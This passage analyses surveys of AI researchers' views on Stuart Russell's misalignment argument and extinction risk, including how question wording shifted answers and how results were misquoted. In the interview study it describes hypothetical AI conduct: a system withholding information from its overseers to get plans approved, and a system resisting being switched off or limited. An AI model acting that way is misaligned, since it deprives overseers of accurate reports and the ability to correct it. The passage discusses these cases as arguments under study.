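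### How one person could hold all these views

The answers seem to conflict partly because the two questions involve different comparisons. For the value question, respondents compared Russell's problem with other problems in AI. For the question on safety research, they compared the effort society should make with the effort it makes now. A vision researcher might think that her time is better spent on vision than on Russell's problem, and also that society should put more effort into safety research.

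The outcome question is about probabilities, and a researcher can give disaster a low probability and still rate the problem as important. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance expects it not to happen, but can still think the risk justifies much more research than it gets, and be irritated by newspaper articles that treat the disaster as imminent.

Many respondents combine optimism with worry, so dividing them into a worried camp and a relaxed one would misdescribe a large share of both. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI more likely than bad ones, but 48% of those optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among people who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

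### Did minds change, or did the field?

The 2016 and 2022 surveys mostly reached different people, so the rise does not show that anyone changed their mind. The organisers contacted 1,634 authors in 2016 and about 4,271 in 2022, when they contacted half of the roughly 8,500 eligible authors. Even if all 1,634 from 2016 had still been publishing at these conferences in 2021, they would have made up only 19% of those eligible for the 2022 survey.

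So much turnover could produce the whole rise without a single change of mind. Suppose the earlier authors were still 19% of the field, and 39% of them still called Russell's problem very important or higher. To bring the total to 58%, the share among newcomers would have to be

(58 − 0.19 × 39) / 0.81 ≈ 62%

Many researchers had entered the field after *Superintelligence* and the public debate that followed it. They may have encountered the alignment problem as an ordinary research topic rather than as a provocation from outsiders.

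A 23-point gap between newcomers and established researchers would be large, however, and the available evidence on seniority suggests a smaller one. In 2023, 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 54% of those who had spent at least five years in their field. The median respondent had worked in their area for about five years, so the figure for newer researchers was probably around 61%, only 7 points higher than for the rest. If the two groups differ no more than that on Russell's problem, some of the rise must have come from established researchers taking the problem more seriously. This is only weak evidence, though, because the 2023 comparison is about a different question. Breaking down the answers to the Russell question by years in the field would be a better test.

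The 2022 matched panel would be the best test of change, because new arrivals in the field could not affect it. According to AI Impacts, the organisers contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues. But the panel's results seem never to have been published. They are not on AI Impacts' page on the 2022 survey or in the long article in which Grace and colleagues compare 2016, 2022 and 2023.

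The published results of an earlier panel show why such results would be useful. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues went back in 2019 to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to the same person's earlier answers. The forecast for HLMI barely changed between everyone who answered in 2016 and the new sample from 2019, moving from 2058 to 2060. Among the 49 matched people, it moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the 14-year shift was not statistically significant, so it may be noise. If it was real, researchers who had been in the field since 2016 were pushing their dates back while the forecast for the field as a whole barely changed.

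The 2022 panel was probably small too. If 2016 respondents replied at the same rate as in 2019, about 84 took part, and perhaps 35 of those had answered the Russell question in 2016. A group that small could easily fail to show a real 19-point rise. Still, their answers would be the only direct evidence on whether individual researchers changed their minds about Russell's problem.

### "Broad support" and "70 percent agreed"

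In her summary for AI Impacts, Grace based the claim of broad support for AI safety arguments on four survey results from 2016. Two thirds of respondents thought Russell's problem was at least moderately important, and a third thought it was at least as valuable to work on as other problems. Nearly half wanted more safety research, and the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5%.

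The figure of one third undermines her case. If a third of researchers thought the problem at least as valuable to work on as others, nearly two thirds thought it less valuable, which is hardly broad support for the conclusion that people should be working on it. Her description fits 2022 better than the year she was describing, because by 2022, 60% thought the problem at least as valuable as others and 69% wanted more safety research. She was more guarded about the median estimate of a 5% chance of disaster. She thought it deserved special attention when scientists gave their own project such odds, but added that the estimate might only reflect how poorly people handle small probabilities.

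The philosopher Toby Ord cited the 2016 survey in his book on existential risk, *The Precipice* (2020), as perhaps the best evidence of what people working on AI really believe. According to Ord, 70% of them "agreed with Stuart Russell's broad argument" that advanced AI is risky. He also reported that 48% wanted safety research to get more priority and 12% wanted it to get less. He asked how many other fields there are in which a typical leading researcher would see a one in twenty chance that achieving the field's ultimate goal would be extremely bad.

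Ord's other figures are accurate, but he makes the same mistake as Alexander by writing "agreed", and 31 of the 70 percentage points come from people who called the problem only moderately important. In the same passage he leaves out the 63% who thought it less valuable to work on than other problems, the result a sceptical reader would most want to know. He also calls the respondents leading AI researchers, which was true of some, but the median respondent was six years into their career.

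Researchers can rate a problem as important without believing the argument behind it or treating it as a priority. The organisers did ask about belief in the argument for an intelligence explosion, and the answers barely changed. The share of respondents who gave that argument more than a 60% chance of being broadly correct was 29% in 2016, 33% in 2022 and 29% in 2023. Between 2016 and 2022, the share who rated Russell's problem at least very important rose by 19 percentage points. Researchers may have become more convinced by Russell's argument and not by the other, but the contrast does show that ratings of importance can rise a long way without any general increase in belief in arguments about AI risk.

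Politeness alone probably does not explain the ratings. In 2016, 30% of respondents chose one of the two "no" answers, and 18% did in 2022. Nearly two thirds of the 2016 respondents also gave a low rating to the value of working on the problem, which people who were just being agreeable probably would not have done.

Alexander concluded from the 2016 figures that anyone who said real AI researchers did not believe in safety research was now "just empirically wrong". This more modest claim has held up better than his estimate that 70% agreed with the argument. He could not yet say that most researchers wanted more safety research, but he guessed that the share who did might pass 50% in the next survey.

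## How much the wording changed the answers

Changes in the wording of a question moved the ESPAI's forecast date for human-level AI by anything from 17 years to about a century. The organisers measured this by giving different versions of some questions to randomly chosen groups, whose views should differ only by chance. They never tested the Russell question this way, so readers can only infer the effect of its wording from the results for other questions.

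### Years or probabilities

The organisers compared two question formats for every forecast, not only for HLMI. Half of the respondents named the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and half gave the probability that it would happen by set dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. The two formats are logically equivalent, as Grace and colleagues noted, but in 2016 the respondents who gave probabilities predicted later dates for most events.

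The medians that AI Impacts published for that year allow a comparison at the same dates:

| Machines can replace or outdo … | Years from 2016 | Chance by then, people who named years | Chance by then, people who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck drivers | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salespeople | 20 | 90% | 60% |
| Surgeons | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| AI researchers | 50 | 50% | 10% |
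| Humans at every task (HLMI) | 40 | 50% | 30% |

(The HLMI question used 40 years instead of 50 because of a typing error, which the organisers kept in later surveys for consistency.)

The two formats produced similar answers about truck drivers ten years ahead, but answers about AI researchers 50 years ahead differed by a factor of five. One possible reason is that asking people for the year when an event reaches a 90% chance encourages them to assume it will become nearly certain at some point, while people asked about a fixed date can write a small number.

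The gap persisted in 2022, when *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported a combined HLMI forecast of 29 years from people who named years and 46 from people who gave probabilities. In 2023 the figures were 17 and 34. Müller and Bostrom had asked people only to name years, so their median of 2040 would probably have been later if they had asked for probabilities.

### Tasks or occupations

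Asking about occupations instead of tasks made a larger difference. Some respondents forecast when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), and others forecast when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply ("full automation of labor"). In 2016, the median time until a 50% chance was 40 years for all tasks and 90 years for all occupations. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for tasks and 0.01% for occupations.

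A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so full automation should not come later than HLMI. Yet in all three surveys the combined forecasts, as Grace and colleagues report them, put it more than 60 years later:

| Year with a 50% chance | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (HLMI) | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap in years | 77 | 104 | 69 |

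Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differed, and they point out that the questions differed in other ways too. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before forecasting full automation, respondents also had to give automation dates for four particular jobs and then for a job they expected to be among the last automated.

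The list of jobs seems the more likely cause. People who worked through it in 2016 gave 50 years for AI researchers alone, ten years more than other respondents gave for every task. Thinking about particular jobs may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. But their answers were also inconsistent. The median was 100 years for a job among the last to become automatable and 90 years for all jobs, even though the second can't happen before the first.

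The organisers' headline dates come from the question about tasks. Grace acknowledged in 2022 that leaving out the question about occupations biased the result, and expected that question to give later dates. Between 2016 and 2022 the date for all tasks moved one year earlier, but the date for all occupations moved 26 years later. The 26-year shift may be partly chance, since the question about occupations had only 97 answers in 2016 and 202 in 2022.

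### Extinction and loss of control

The original question on outcomes mentioned human extinction only as an example of something "extremely bad". In 2022 the organisers added two direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and in 2023 they added a version with a time limit. Each went to a different random group of respondents.

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Median, 2022 | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Answers, 2023 | Gave at least 10%, 2023 |
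|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 162 | 10% | 661 | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% | 655 | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could ruin humanity. Someone might also use an obedient system to design a virus. A consistent person therefore can't give ruin from loss of control a higher probability than ruin from AI advances in general, but the 2022 medians were 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general.

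One of the two explanations AI Impacts offers is chance. Different people answered the two questions, so the results didn't have to agree. Grace adds that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%, so a few different respondents could have moved it from one to the other.

The other explanation is the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a mental picture. People may think "an earthquake will break the dam" is more likely than "the dam will break", although the first cannot happen without the second. Losing control of a machine is a familiar story, while the phrase "future AI advances" does not bring a particular picture to mind.

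The larger samples of 2023 help to separate these explanations. The share giving at least 10% was 4 points higher for loss of control than for AI advances in general, but the margin of error was about 5 points, so the difference could still be due to chance. However, the difference was in this direction in both years, and consistent respondents should have produced the opposite. Adding a 100-year limit lowered the share by 6 points, as it should have. Respondents seem to have noticed that a deadline made the event less likely, but not that a specific cause did too. This supports the heuristic as at least part of the explanation. The small gap in shares also shows that the medians of 5% and 10% exaggerate the disagreement between two groups with fairly similar answers.

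The older question drew less alarming answers. In 2023 only 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10%, although they could count disasters other than extinction and had to assume that HLMI would exist. They also had to divide 100 points among five outcomes, including two good ones, which may have left fewer points for the worst. Thomas Dietterich complained in Scientific American that almost any answer could support alarming conclusions when respondents must assume HLMI, but the direct questions drew more alarming answers without that assumption.

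In the same article, Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took the 2023 survey and regretted it, objected that the organisers asked about extinction without specifying a mechanism. He was right that this makes the answers hard to interpret, but the loss-of-control result suggests that specifying one might have produced higher numbers.

The direct questions also combine literal extinction with disempowerment. In a reply for AI Impacts, Grace concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability was for each. She sees some evidence that the share for extinction is low, since several respondents wrote in other risks.

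### Percentages and lightning strikes

Grace and colleagues cite a far larger effect from a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which asked college-educated members of the public to estimate existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked.

The researchers got the lower answers by giving people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asking for an answer in the form "1-in-X". If AI researchers reacted the same way, the 5% median would mean little, because it might only reflect the habit of writing small chances as whole percentages.

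Grace gives AI Impacts several reasons to doubt this:

- Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5.
- Many respondents gave 10% or 50%. It would be strange if those answers, too, stood for minuscule chances, or if people giving 5% were confused and people giving 10% were not.
- She knows of only one study with this result, and even if others confirm it, the lower numbers need not be the more accurate ones.
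- People who had thought a lot about the subject should have come across other small risks and lowered their estimates, but they gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than people who had thought less.

Her point about the rest of the answers is the most persuasive, since confusion about tiny numbers can't easily explain why half of a group gave 10% or more. Her point about whole numbers is weaker, because some people may use 5% loosely to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out", without having a smaller number in mind. Her last point depends on who chooses to think about the subject, since worried people may think about it more.

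A reader commenting on the EA Forum post *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* questioned whether respondents had thought such answers through. According to the post, researchers' public behaviour did not fit the idea that half of them saw a 10% chance of catastrophe. If many respondents made up a number on the spot, that would explain both the mismatch and the effects of wording. The survey organisers could test this by giving half of their respondents the lightning example and the "1-in-X" format.

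### An example that changed nothing

At least one change of wording did not matter. In 2016 and 2022 the organisers defined AI safety research with four examples, none of which mentioned discrimination. In 2023 they gave half of the respondents a fifth example, on methods for finding and reducing bias in AI models. If many researchers cared about bias but not about existential risk, the new example should have increased support for safety research.

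The example did not detectably change the answers. Grace and colleagues compared the two groups, 1,329 people in all, and found a difference of 0.03 standard deviations (p = .564). If the example had no effect, a difference at least that large would still appear more than half the time. With so many respondents, the test would probably have detected a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation, which is still a small effect.

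This comes closest to testing the Russell question, because respondents answered both questions by choosing a verbal rating rather than estimating a date or a probability. Such ratings may be more stable than forecasts. But adding one example to a list of four is a small change, and respondents may already have had settled views on safety research.

### The untested wording of the Russell question

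The effect of the Russell question's wording on the answers can only be inferred. But several features of the question would worry a survey designer, and most of them make a "yes" more likely.

Three of the five answers on importance begin with "yes" and two with "no". Survey designers usually prefer balanced options, partly because people without a firm view tend to pick the middle of a list. Here the middle option is "a moderately important problem", so people who pick it for that reason are counted as saying "yes". In 2022, 58% of respondents chose "very important" or higher and 18% said "no". If everyone who chose the middle option had no real opinion, 76% of those with an opinion said "yes". The same calculation for 2016 gives 57%.

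The question had no "don't know" option. Respondents could skip it, but few people skipped anything in these surveys. Pollsters have long found that people who would choose "don't know" often give an opinion if that option is missing. A researcher who had never considered misaligned goals before reading the passage therefore probably rated their importance anyway. Such ratings could have added to either side, but they make the percentages look more like settled judgements than they are.

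The organisers also named the argument's author, whose textbook many respondents must have studied. People are often more willing to accept a claim from someone they respect. For the intelligence explosion, the organisers wrote only that "some people have argued" for it, and offered five evenly spaced bands of probability. Respondents were much less favourable to that argument, but it is also a bolder claim, so the difference can't be attributed to wording.

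The passage itself may also have influenced the answers. It includes the words "Now we have a problem" shortly before respondents are asked whether there is a problem, and it ends with the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, three stories in which a wish goes wrong. It contains no counter-argument, although pollsters know that including one can change answers considerably. One fair counter-argument is that people might notice that a system was neglecting something they valued and correct it in time.

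The organisers had to state the argument to ask about it, and quoting Russell was arguably fairer than writing their own version. Any objection they added would have introduced its own slant. They also tested questions by having people think aloud while answering, which helps to catch misunderstandings, though not necessarily persuasion. Respondents who had just read the same passage were far from enthusiastic when they used a balanced scale to rate the value of working on the problem. Even in 2022, more of them chose an answer below the midpoint than above it.

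The effect of wording matters more for some claims than for others. If the wording added 10 points to each "yes" total in 2022, the true share calling the problem at least moderately important would be 72% instead of 82%, still a large majority. The true share calling it at least very important would be 48% instead of 58%, which is no longer a majority.

An experiment could measure how much the wording changed the answers. One version of the question might leave out Russell's name and the stories, and another might add an objection. With the roughly 270 people who probably answered in 2022, a two-way split could have detected only differences of at least about 12 percentage points in the share choosing "very important" or higher. With the 1,322 who answered in 2023, it could have detected differences of about 5 points. The organisers ran such a split that year on the safety research question.

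An open question would be a different check, because it doesn't suggest an answer. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of respondents named existential risk when asked what worried them most, though people can think a problem is important even if something else worries them more.

### Why the years are still comparable

The 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys used the same passage and answer options. If the wording raised the share choosing "very important" or higher by 10 points each time, the true figures for 2016 and 2022 would be 29% and 48% instead of 39% and 58%, but the rise would still be 19 points.

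The HLMI forecasts show that this can work in practice. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast from people who named years fell from 29 years to 17, and the forecast from people who gave probabilities fell from 46 to 34. The two formats differed by 17 years in each survey but showed the same 12-year drop.

But the effect of wording can change over time. The gap between forecasts for tasks and occupations, for example, grew by 27 years between 2016 and 2022. Russell's name might have influenced respondents more in 2022 than in 2016, or the Midas story might have seemed more relevant as AI systems became more capable. The best reason to think the rise was real is that support for safety research grew by 20 points over the same period, on a question that had balanced options and did not mention Russell or Midas.

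### How 162 answers became "half of AI researchers"

In 2023 the answers about losing control of AI became one of the best-known statistics in the debate about AI risk. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, founders of the Center for Humane Technology, used a version of it in their talk "The AI Dilemma". They mentioned the survey three times, according to Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. The talk's YouTube audience was later given as over 1.6 million on their podcast, Your Undivided Attention.

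On 24 March the two published an essay in The New York Times with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, which Fortune (2023) reported the same day. The three opened by asking readers whether they would board a plane if half of its engineers saw a 10% chance of a fatal crash (reposted by Lohre in *Living with Artificial Intelligence, Great read about our future*). They then attributed similar odds about AI to half of "over 700 top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". In Time, the physicist Max Tegmark shortened this to "half of AI researchers".

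Several details had changed along the way:

- **The number of people.** More than 700 people took the survey, but only 162 answered this question.
- **Their employers.** The organisers invited authors of conference papers, not people behind leading companies. In the 2016 survey, which drew on the same two conferences, 82% of respondents worked in academia.
- **The outcome.** "Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" became simply extinction.
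- **The choice of question.** The broader question, about AI advances in general, had a median of 5%, but the talk and the essay used the 10% figure.

On 25 March the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa criticised the comparison of AI with an aeroplane. Giansiracusa (2023) wrote that engineers estimate the risk of a crash from well-understood physics and a great deal of data, whereas the AI estimates were "just made-up numbers". "Made-up" is harsh, but the comparison does make the survey answers seem more precise than they are.

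In a longer fact-check published in May, *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, Sundin (2023) traced the claim to the 162 answers, 81 of which put the risk at 10% or more. Of the 559 people who answered the outcome question, Sundin pointed out, 110 gave an extremely good outcome at least a 50% chance, while only 50 gave an extremely bad outcome at least that chance. Someone quoting the survey as selectively could therefore, Sundin observed, just as easily announce a 50% chance that AI leads to paradise.

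Sundin's main objection, that the response rate was only 4%, was less sound. He divided the 162 answers by the 4,271 people invited, but only a random subset of respondents saw this question, so the relevant response rate is still about 17%. The small number of answers mainly adds chance error, about 8 percentage points either way on the figure of one half. The larger 2023 survey produced almost the same result, with 51% of 661 people giving at least 10%. Techdirt's verdict that the claim is simply false therefore goes too far. It would have been accurate to say that about half of the 162 machine learning researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance that failing to control AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

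To prevent another misreading, AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* explains that a median of 5% means the researcher in the middle of the range gives a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, not that 5% of researchers expect one. Press reports on the 2023 survey introduced a different error. In that survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* reported that nearly 58% "agreed that AI could trigger catastrophic consequences". Someone who gives catastrophe a 1% chance also thinks it could happen, but is not counted in the 58%.

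## What other studies of researchers found

Vael Gates (2022), in *Risks from Advanced AI (June 2022)*, describes finding out what researchers think of the value-misalignment argument by presenting it to them in conversation and letting them object. Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, cold-emailed AI researchers and interviewed them by video for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, the 97 interviews took place in February and March 2022. Five interviewees came from outside recommendations, and the other 92 were chosen at random from submissions to the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences. The 2022 ESPAI drew on the same two conferences and opened about three months after the last interview, so the two studies sampled almost the same population.

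### The argument in conversation

Interviewees gave their opinion of two claims. The first was that a highly intelligent system will not optimise exactly what its designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such a system will have a reason to stop people from switching it off or limiting it, and that this is also dangerous. These are close to Russell's two premises, with the added claim that each behaviour is dangerous.

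The interviewer illustrated the claims with the example of an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people. In the second example, the AI gets its plans approved by leaving information out of a memo to its human overseers.

The interviewees were judging whether each claim was valid. Their answers therefore measure belief, which the Russell question does not.

| Claim | Gave an opinion | Called it valid at some point | Called it invalid at some point |
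|---|---|---|---|
| The system will miss its designers' intentions | 95 | 55 (58%) | 58 (61%) |
| The system will resist being switched off or limited | 91 | 55 (60%) | 51 (56%) |

The percentages in each row add up to more than 100 because some people called the same claim both valid and invalid in the course of an hour. Of 95 people, 55 (58%) called the first claim valid and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. That leaves at most 37 people, or 39%, who called it valid and never called it invalid, so 58% is a generous count of those who accepted it. Fewer people accepted the whole argument. Among the 68 academics with a recorded opinion on both claims, 44% called both valid at some point.

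About as many interviewees accepted the second claim as the first. This is surprising because, in the 2023 ESPAI, taking action to attain power was the only one of 11 traits that the median respondent thought less likely than not. But those respondents predicted what some advanced systems would do by 2043, while the interviewees judged what a highly intelligent system would have a reason to do, whenever it arrived. Avoiding being switched off is also a more modest aim than attaining power.

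Several things make these percentages less reliable. Gates recalled that the response rate was usually below 5%, and thought this favoured friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to help or to be paid. Such people may also be reluctant to contradict an interviewer who has just argued for a view. The invitation did not mention AI safety, though one of its sample questions was about AI's largest benefits and risks. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interview period, and Gates suspected that this made the world seem less stable to some interviewees. One person sorted most of the answers into categories, without a systematic second check. With 95 people, chance alone could shift the 58% by about 10 points either way.

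### Why interviewees rejected it

The most common objections to the first claim, as *Interviews* lists them, were:

- The ordinary course of AI development will solve the problem.
- People have alignment problems too, which limits how much worse AI could be.
- Developers will test systems and add safeguards before using them in the real world.
- Nobody will design the objective in a way that causes the problem.
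- Alignment does not have to be perfect.

Only the fourth comes close to contradicting Russell's first premise. A researcher who holds the fifth accepts the premise but denies that a small mismatch does much harm, just as people get by with incomplete contracts. The first and third are predictions that somebody will deal with the problem, and a researcher could make either one and still think the problem important, as bridge engineers do about collapses they expect to prevent.

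This helps reconcile the interviews with the 2022 ESPAI, in which 82% of respondents called Russell's problem at least moderately important. A researcher who told the interviewer that the claim was invalid because testing would catch any fault could have chosen "moderately important" on the survey without contradiction. If about 24% of researchers think this way, they would account for the entire gap between 58% and 82%.

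Interviewees raised similar objections to the second claim, saying that designers would not build a system with such incentives, or that people or other AI systems would be watching it. Seventeen interviewees said they were more worried about people misusing AI than about misalignment, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

Acceptance varied by field. More than 80% of the 17 people in near-term safety and related areas, such as privacy and fairness, accepted the first claim, compared with fewer than half of the 19 in computer vision. These groups are tiny, but the difference is plausible because specialists in what goes wrong with AI systems are probably more receptive to the claim than others.

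Researchers' familiarity with the subject was not clearly linked to their views. About three quarters of the interviewees had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment. Thirty of the 55 people who accepted the first claim had never heard of alignment. Acceptance was roughly 53% among people new to the term and 64% among the rest, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates looked for traits that predicted a researcher's reaction and called it "a messy process". The result fits Grace's 2023 finding that respondents who had thought little about the subject gave the same median risk of extinction as everyone else.

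### Lasting effects and willingness to work on it

Five to six months later, 86 of the interviewees received a short set of follow-up questions, and 82 answered. Of these, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% had done something new at work because of it.

The follow-up did not record the direction in which participants' beliefs had moved. Those who had accepted the first claim were less likely to report a lasting effect (45%) than the others (about 60%), so a lasting effect does not necessarily mean that someone became more worried. Some of the sceptics may have been persuaded later, and others may just have found the conversation interesting.

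Either way, many of these researchers cannot have had settled views beforehand if an hour's conversation could affect them for months. That supports the worry about the Russell question's missing "don't know" option.

The interviews also show the same gap between accepting the argument and acting on it as ESPAI. Of the 55 people with a recorded answer about working on alignment, 13 were potentially interested and 3 were already doing it. Nearly all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or to have a more specific research question or some incentive. Among people who gave an opinion on both matters, 32% of those who accepted the first claim were interested in alignment work or already doing it, compared with 31% of those who did not. The second group had only about 13 people, and the interviewer tended not to ask firm sceptics about working on alignment, so the similarity may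 be a coincidence. Those who were not interested mostly said that they had other priorities and skills. This is an ordinary reason to leave an important problem to others, and it may also explain many of the low ratings that ESPAI respondents gave to the value of working on Russell's problem.

### The survey of 2019

Zhang and colleagues ran their survey between the first two ESPAI surveys and repeated one of the ESPAI questions. In September and October 2019 they wrote to 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and they report 524 responses, a rate of 20%. A companion paper by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, reports the same 524 responses out of 3,030 people, a rate of 17%. The larger number includes people who had taken the 2016 survey. If some of the 524 responses came from them, 17% is the better figure. The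 2022 ESPAI also had a response rate of 17%.

The question about the long-run outcome of HLMI was answered by 373 people. Their median probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 2%, compared with 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Most of them had read a milder definition of HLMI, under which machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in overall outlook between these respondents and the recontacted ones, who had read the original definition, although a machine that meets the milder definition might seem less dangerous than one that beats everybody at everything.

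Medians of small probabilities jump between round numbers, so an average is a better guide to the trend. Zhang and colleagues scored each outcome on a scale on which "on balance good" counts as 1 and "more or less neutral" as 0. Extending the scale to 2 and −2 for the extremes gives

outlook = 2 × extremely good + good − bad − 2 × extremely bad

where each term is the average probability of that outcome. The 2016 averages give 0.54 + 0.30 − 0.14 − 0.18 = 0.52, which matches the published score for that year. The same sum for the later ESPAI surveys extends the series:

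| Survey | Outlook, from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|
| 2016 ESPAI | 0.52 |
| 2019, Zhang and colleagues | 0.59 |
| 2022 ESPAI | 0.29 |
| 2023 ESPAI | 0.39 |

The rise of 0.07 from 2016 to 2019 was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.08), so a fall of 0.30 between samples of similar size is far too large to be chance. ESPAI alone shows only that researchers became less optimistic at some point in the six years after 2016. With the 2019 result added, the change seems to have come between autumn 2019 and summer 2022, so it cannot have been a reaction to ChatGPT, which came out later in 2022.

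In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that 68% of researchers wanted AI safety to have more priority than it did, compared with just under half in 2016 and 69% in the 2022 ESPAI. Taken at face value, these figures mean that nearly all of the growth in support for safety research had happened by 2019, while researchers were still as hopeful about the future as before.

The increase is less certain because the two surveys defined safety research differently. In 2016 it meant work aimed mainly at minimising risks, with long-term existential risk among the examples. In 2019 it meant making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, which is harder to oppose. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this change may explain some of the increase. The 2023 experiment found that an extra example made no difference, but this is only mildly reassuring because the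 organisers left the rest of the definition unchanged. However, respondents in 2019 could answer "I don't know", so the high figure does not depend on forcing people to take a position.

Respondents to the same survey rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage each of 13 issues over the next ten years. One was value alignment, described as making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values". Researchers rated almost every issue at about 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 3. Value alignment was not among their top five, which were bias in criminal justice, the safety of self-driving vehicles, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy and mass surveillance. Researchers also rated value alignment as significantly less important than the American public had in a 2018 survey. Misaligned goals also ranked below several more immediate concerns in the 2023 ESPAI.

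### Researchers who work on language

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP) in May and June 2022. NLP is the branch of AI that deals with human language and produced today's chatbots. The survey targeted people with at least two recent papers at the field's main venues. The team counted 6,323 such people and received answers from 327 of them, about 5%.

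The team recruited very differently from the ESPAI organisers, writing to the field's membership list, posting on Twitter, and handing out stickers at a conference in Dublin. The 37% of respondents who had heard of the survey through Twitter chose to take part much more actively than someone who answers a personal email. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the field's professional association.

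Of the respondents who took a side, 36% agreed with the statement that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The statement drew many complaints. Some respondents would have agreed with a statement about something less extreme than nuclear war, and Michael and colleagues infer that 36% understates the share who are seriously concerned about harm from AI. Others objected that AI systems do not make decisions, since people choose the data, the design and how the systems are used.

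The statement is broader than Russell's argument in that an AI decision could cause a catastrophe without any mismatch of goals, for example if a military system misread a radar signal. It is also narrower, because a researcher could think misaligned goals are an important problem without expecting anything on the scale of nuclear war. The most similar ESPAI question is from 2023, when Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI within 100 years, and 41% gave a probability of at least 10%. If "plausible" means roughly a one in ten chance, the two results are close, even though the surveys covered different fields and recruited respondents differently.

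In this survey too, some respondents were both hopeful and fearful. About 87% expected NLP research to have a positive effect on the world, and 32% of that group also found a catastrophe plausible.

Among women, 46% found a catastrophe plausible, a higher share than among respondents in general. In ESPAI, by contrast, women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Women were also under-represented in ESPAI, and it is unclear from the two surveys whether more answers from women would make its results more or less alarming.

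Michael and colleagues' survey was unusual in also asking respondents to guess how many other researchers would agree with each statement. Of the respondents, 58% thought that AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for the field, and 57% thought recent progress was a significant step towards it. Respondents correctly expected both statements to divide researchers about evenly.

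Respondents' guesses about their colleagues' views were much less accurate on other questions. On average, they guessed that 47% of colleagues believed larger versions of existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. They also underestimated by more than 15 percentage points how many thought the field's future effect would be good, perhaps because pessimists were more prominent in public. This suggests that even a survey with a 5% response rate is a better guide to opinion in the field than a researcher's impression.

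### Surveys since 2023

The 2023 ESPAI was the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues was 53% larger, at about 4,250 people. AI Impacts compared the two and reports that O'Donovan's team had a 4% response rate, did not make clear how it chose whom to invite, and apparently excluded 20% of the completed surveys. Grace wrote this comparison to defend her own survey, so she was not a neutral judge, but unclear selection is a serious weakness in any survey.

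The response rate alone has a limited effect on the error. For the same difference between respondents and non-respondents, a rate of 4% produces an error only about an eighth larger than a rate of 15%. The bigger concern is that the few who answer a survey with such a low rate may be a more unusual group, which would make the difference itself larger. The extra respondents reduce the chance error on a figure near 50% from about 1.9 points to 1.5, but they don't correct for this difference.

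The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys many of the same people repeatedly, as the unpublished 2022 matched panel was meant to do for ESPAI. Its experts include AI scientists, but also industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also surveys superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5% of experts in the April and May 2026 wave expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, as did 69.8% of superforecasters and 42% of the public.

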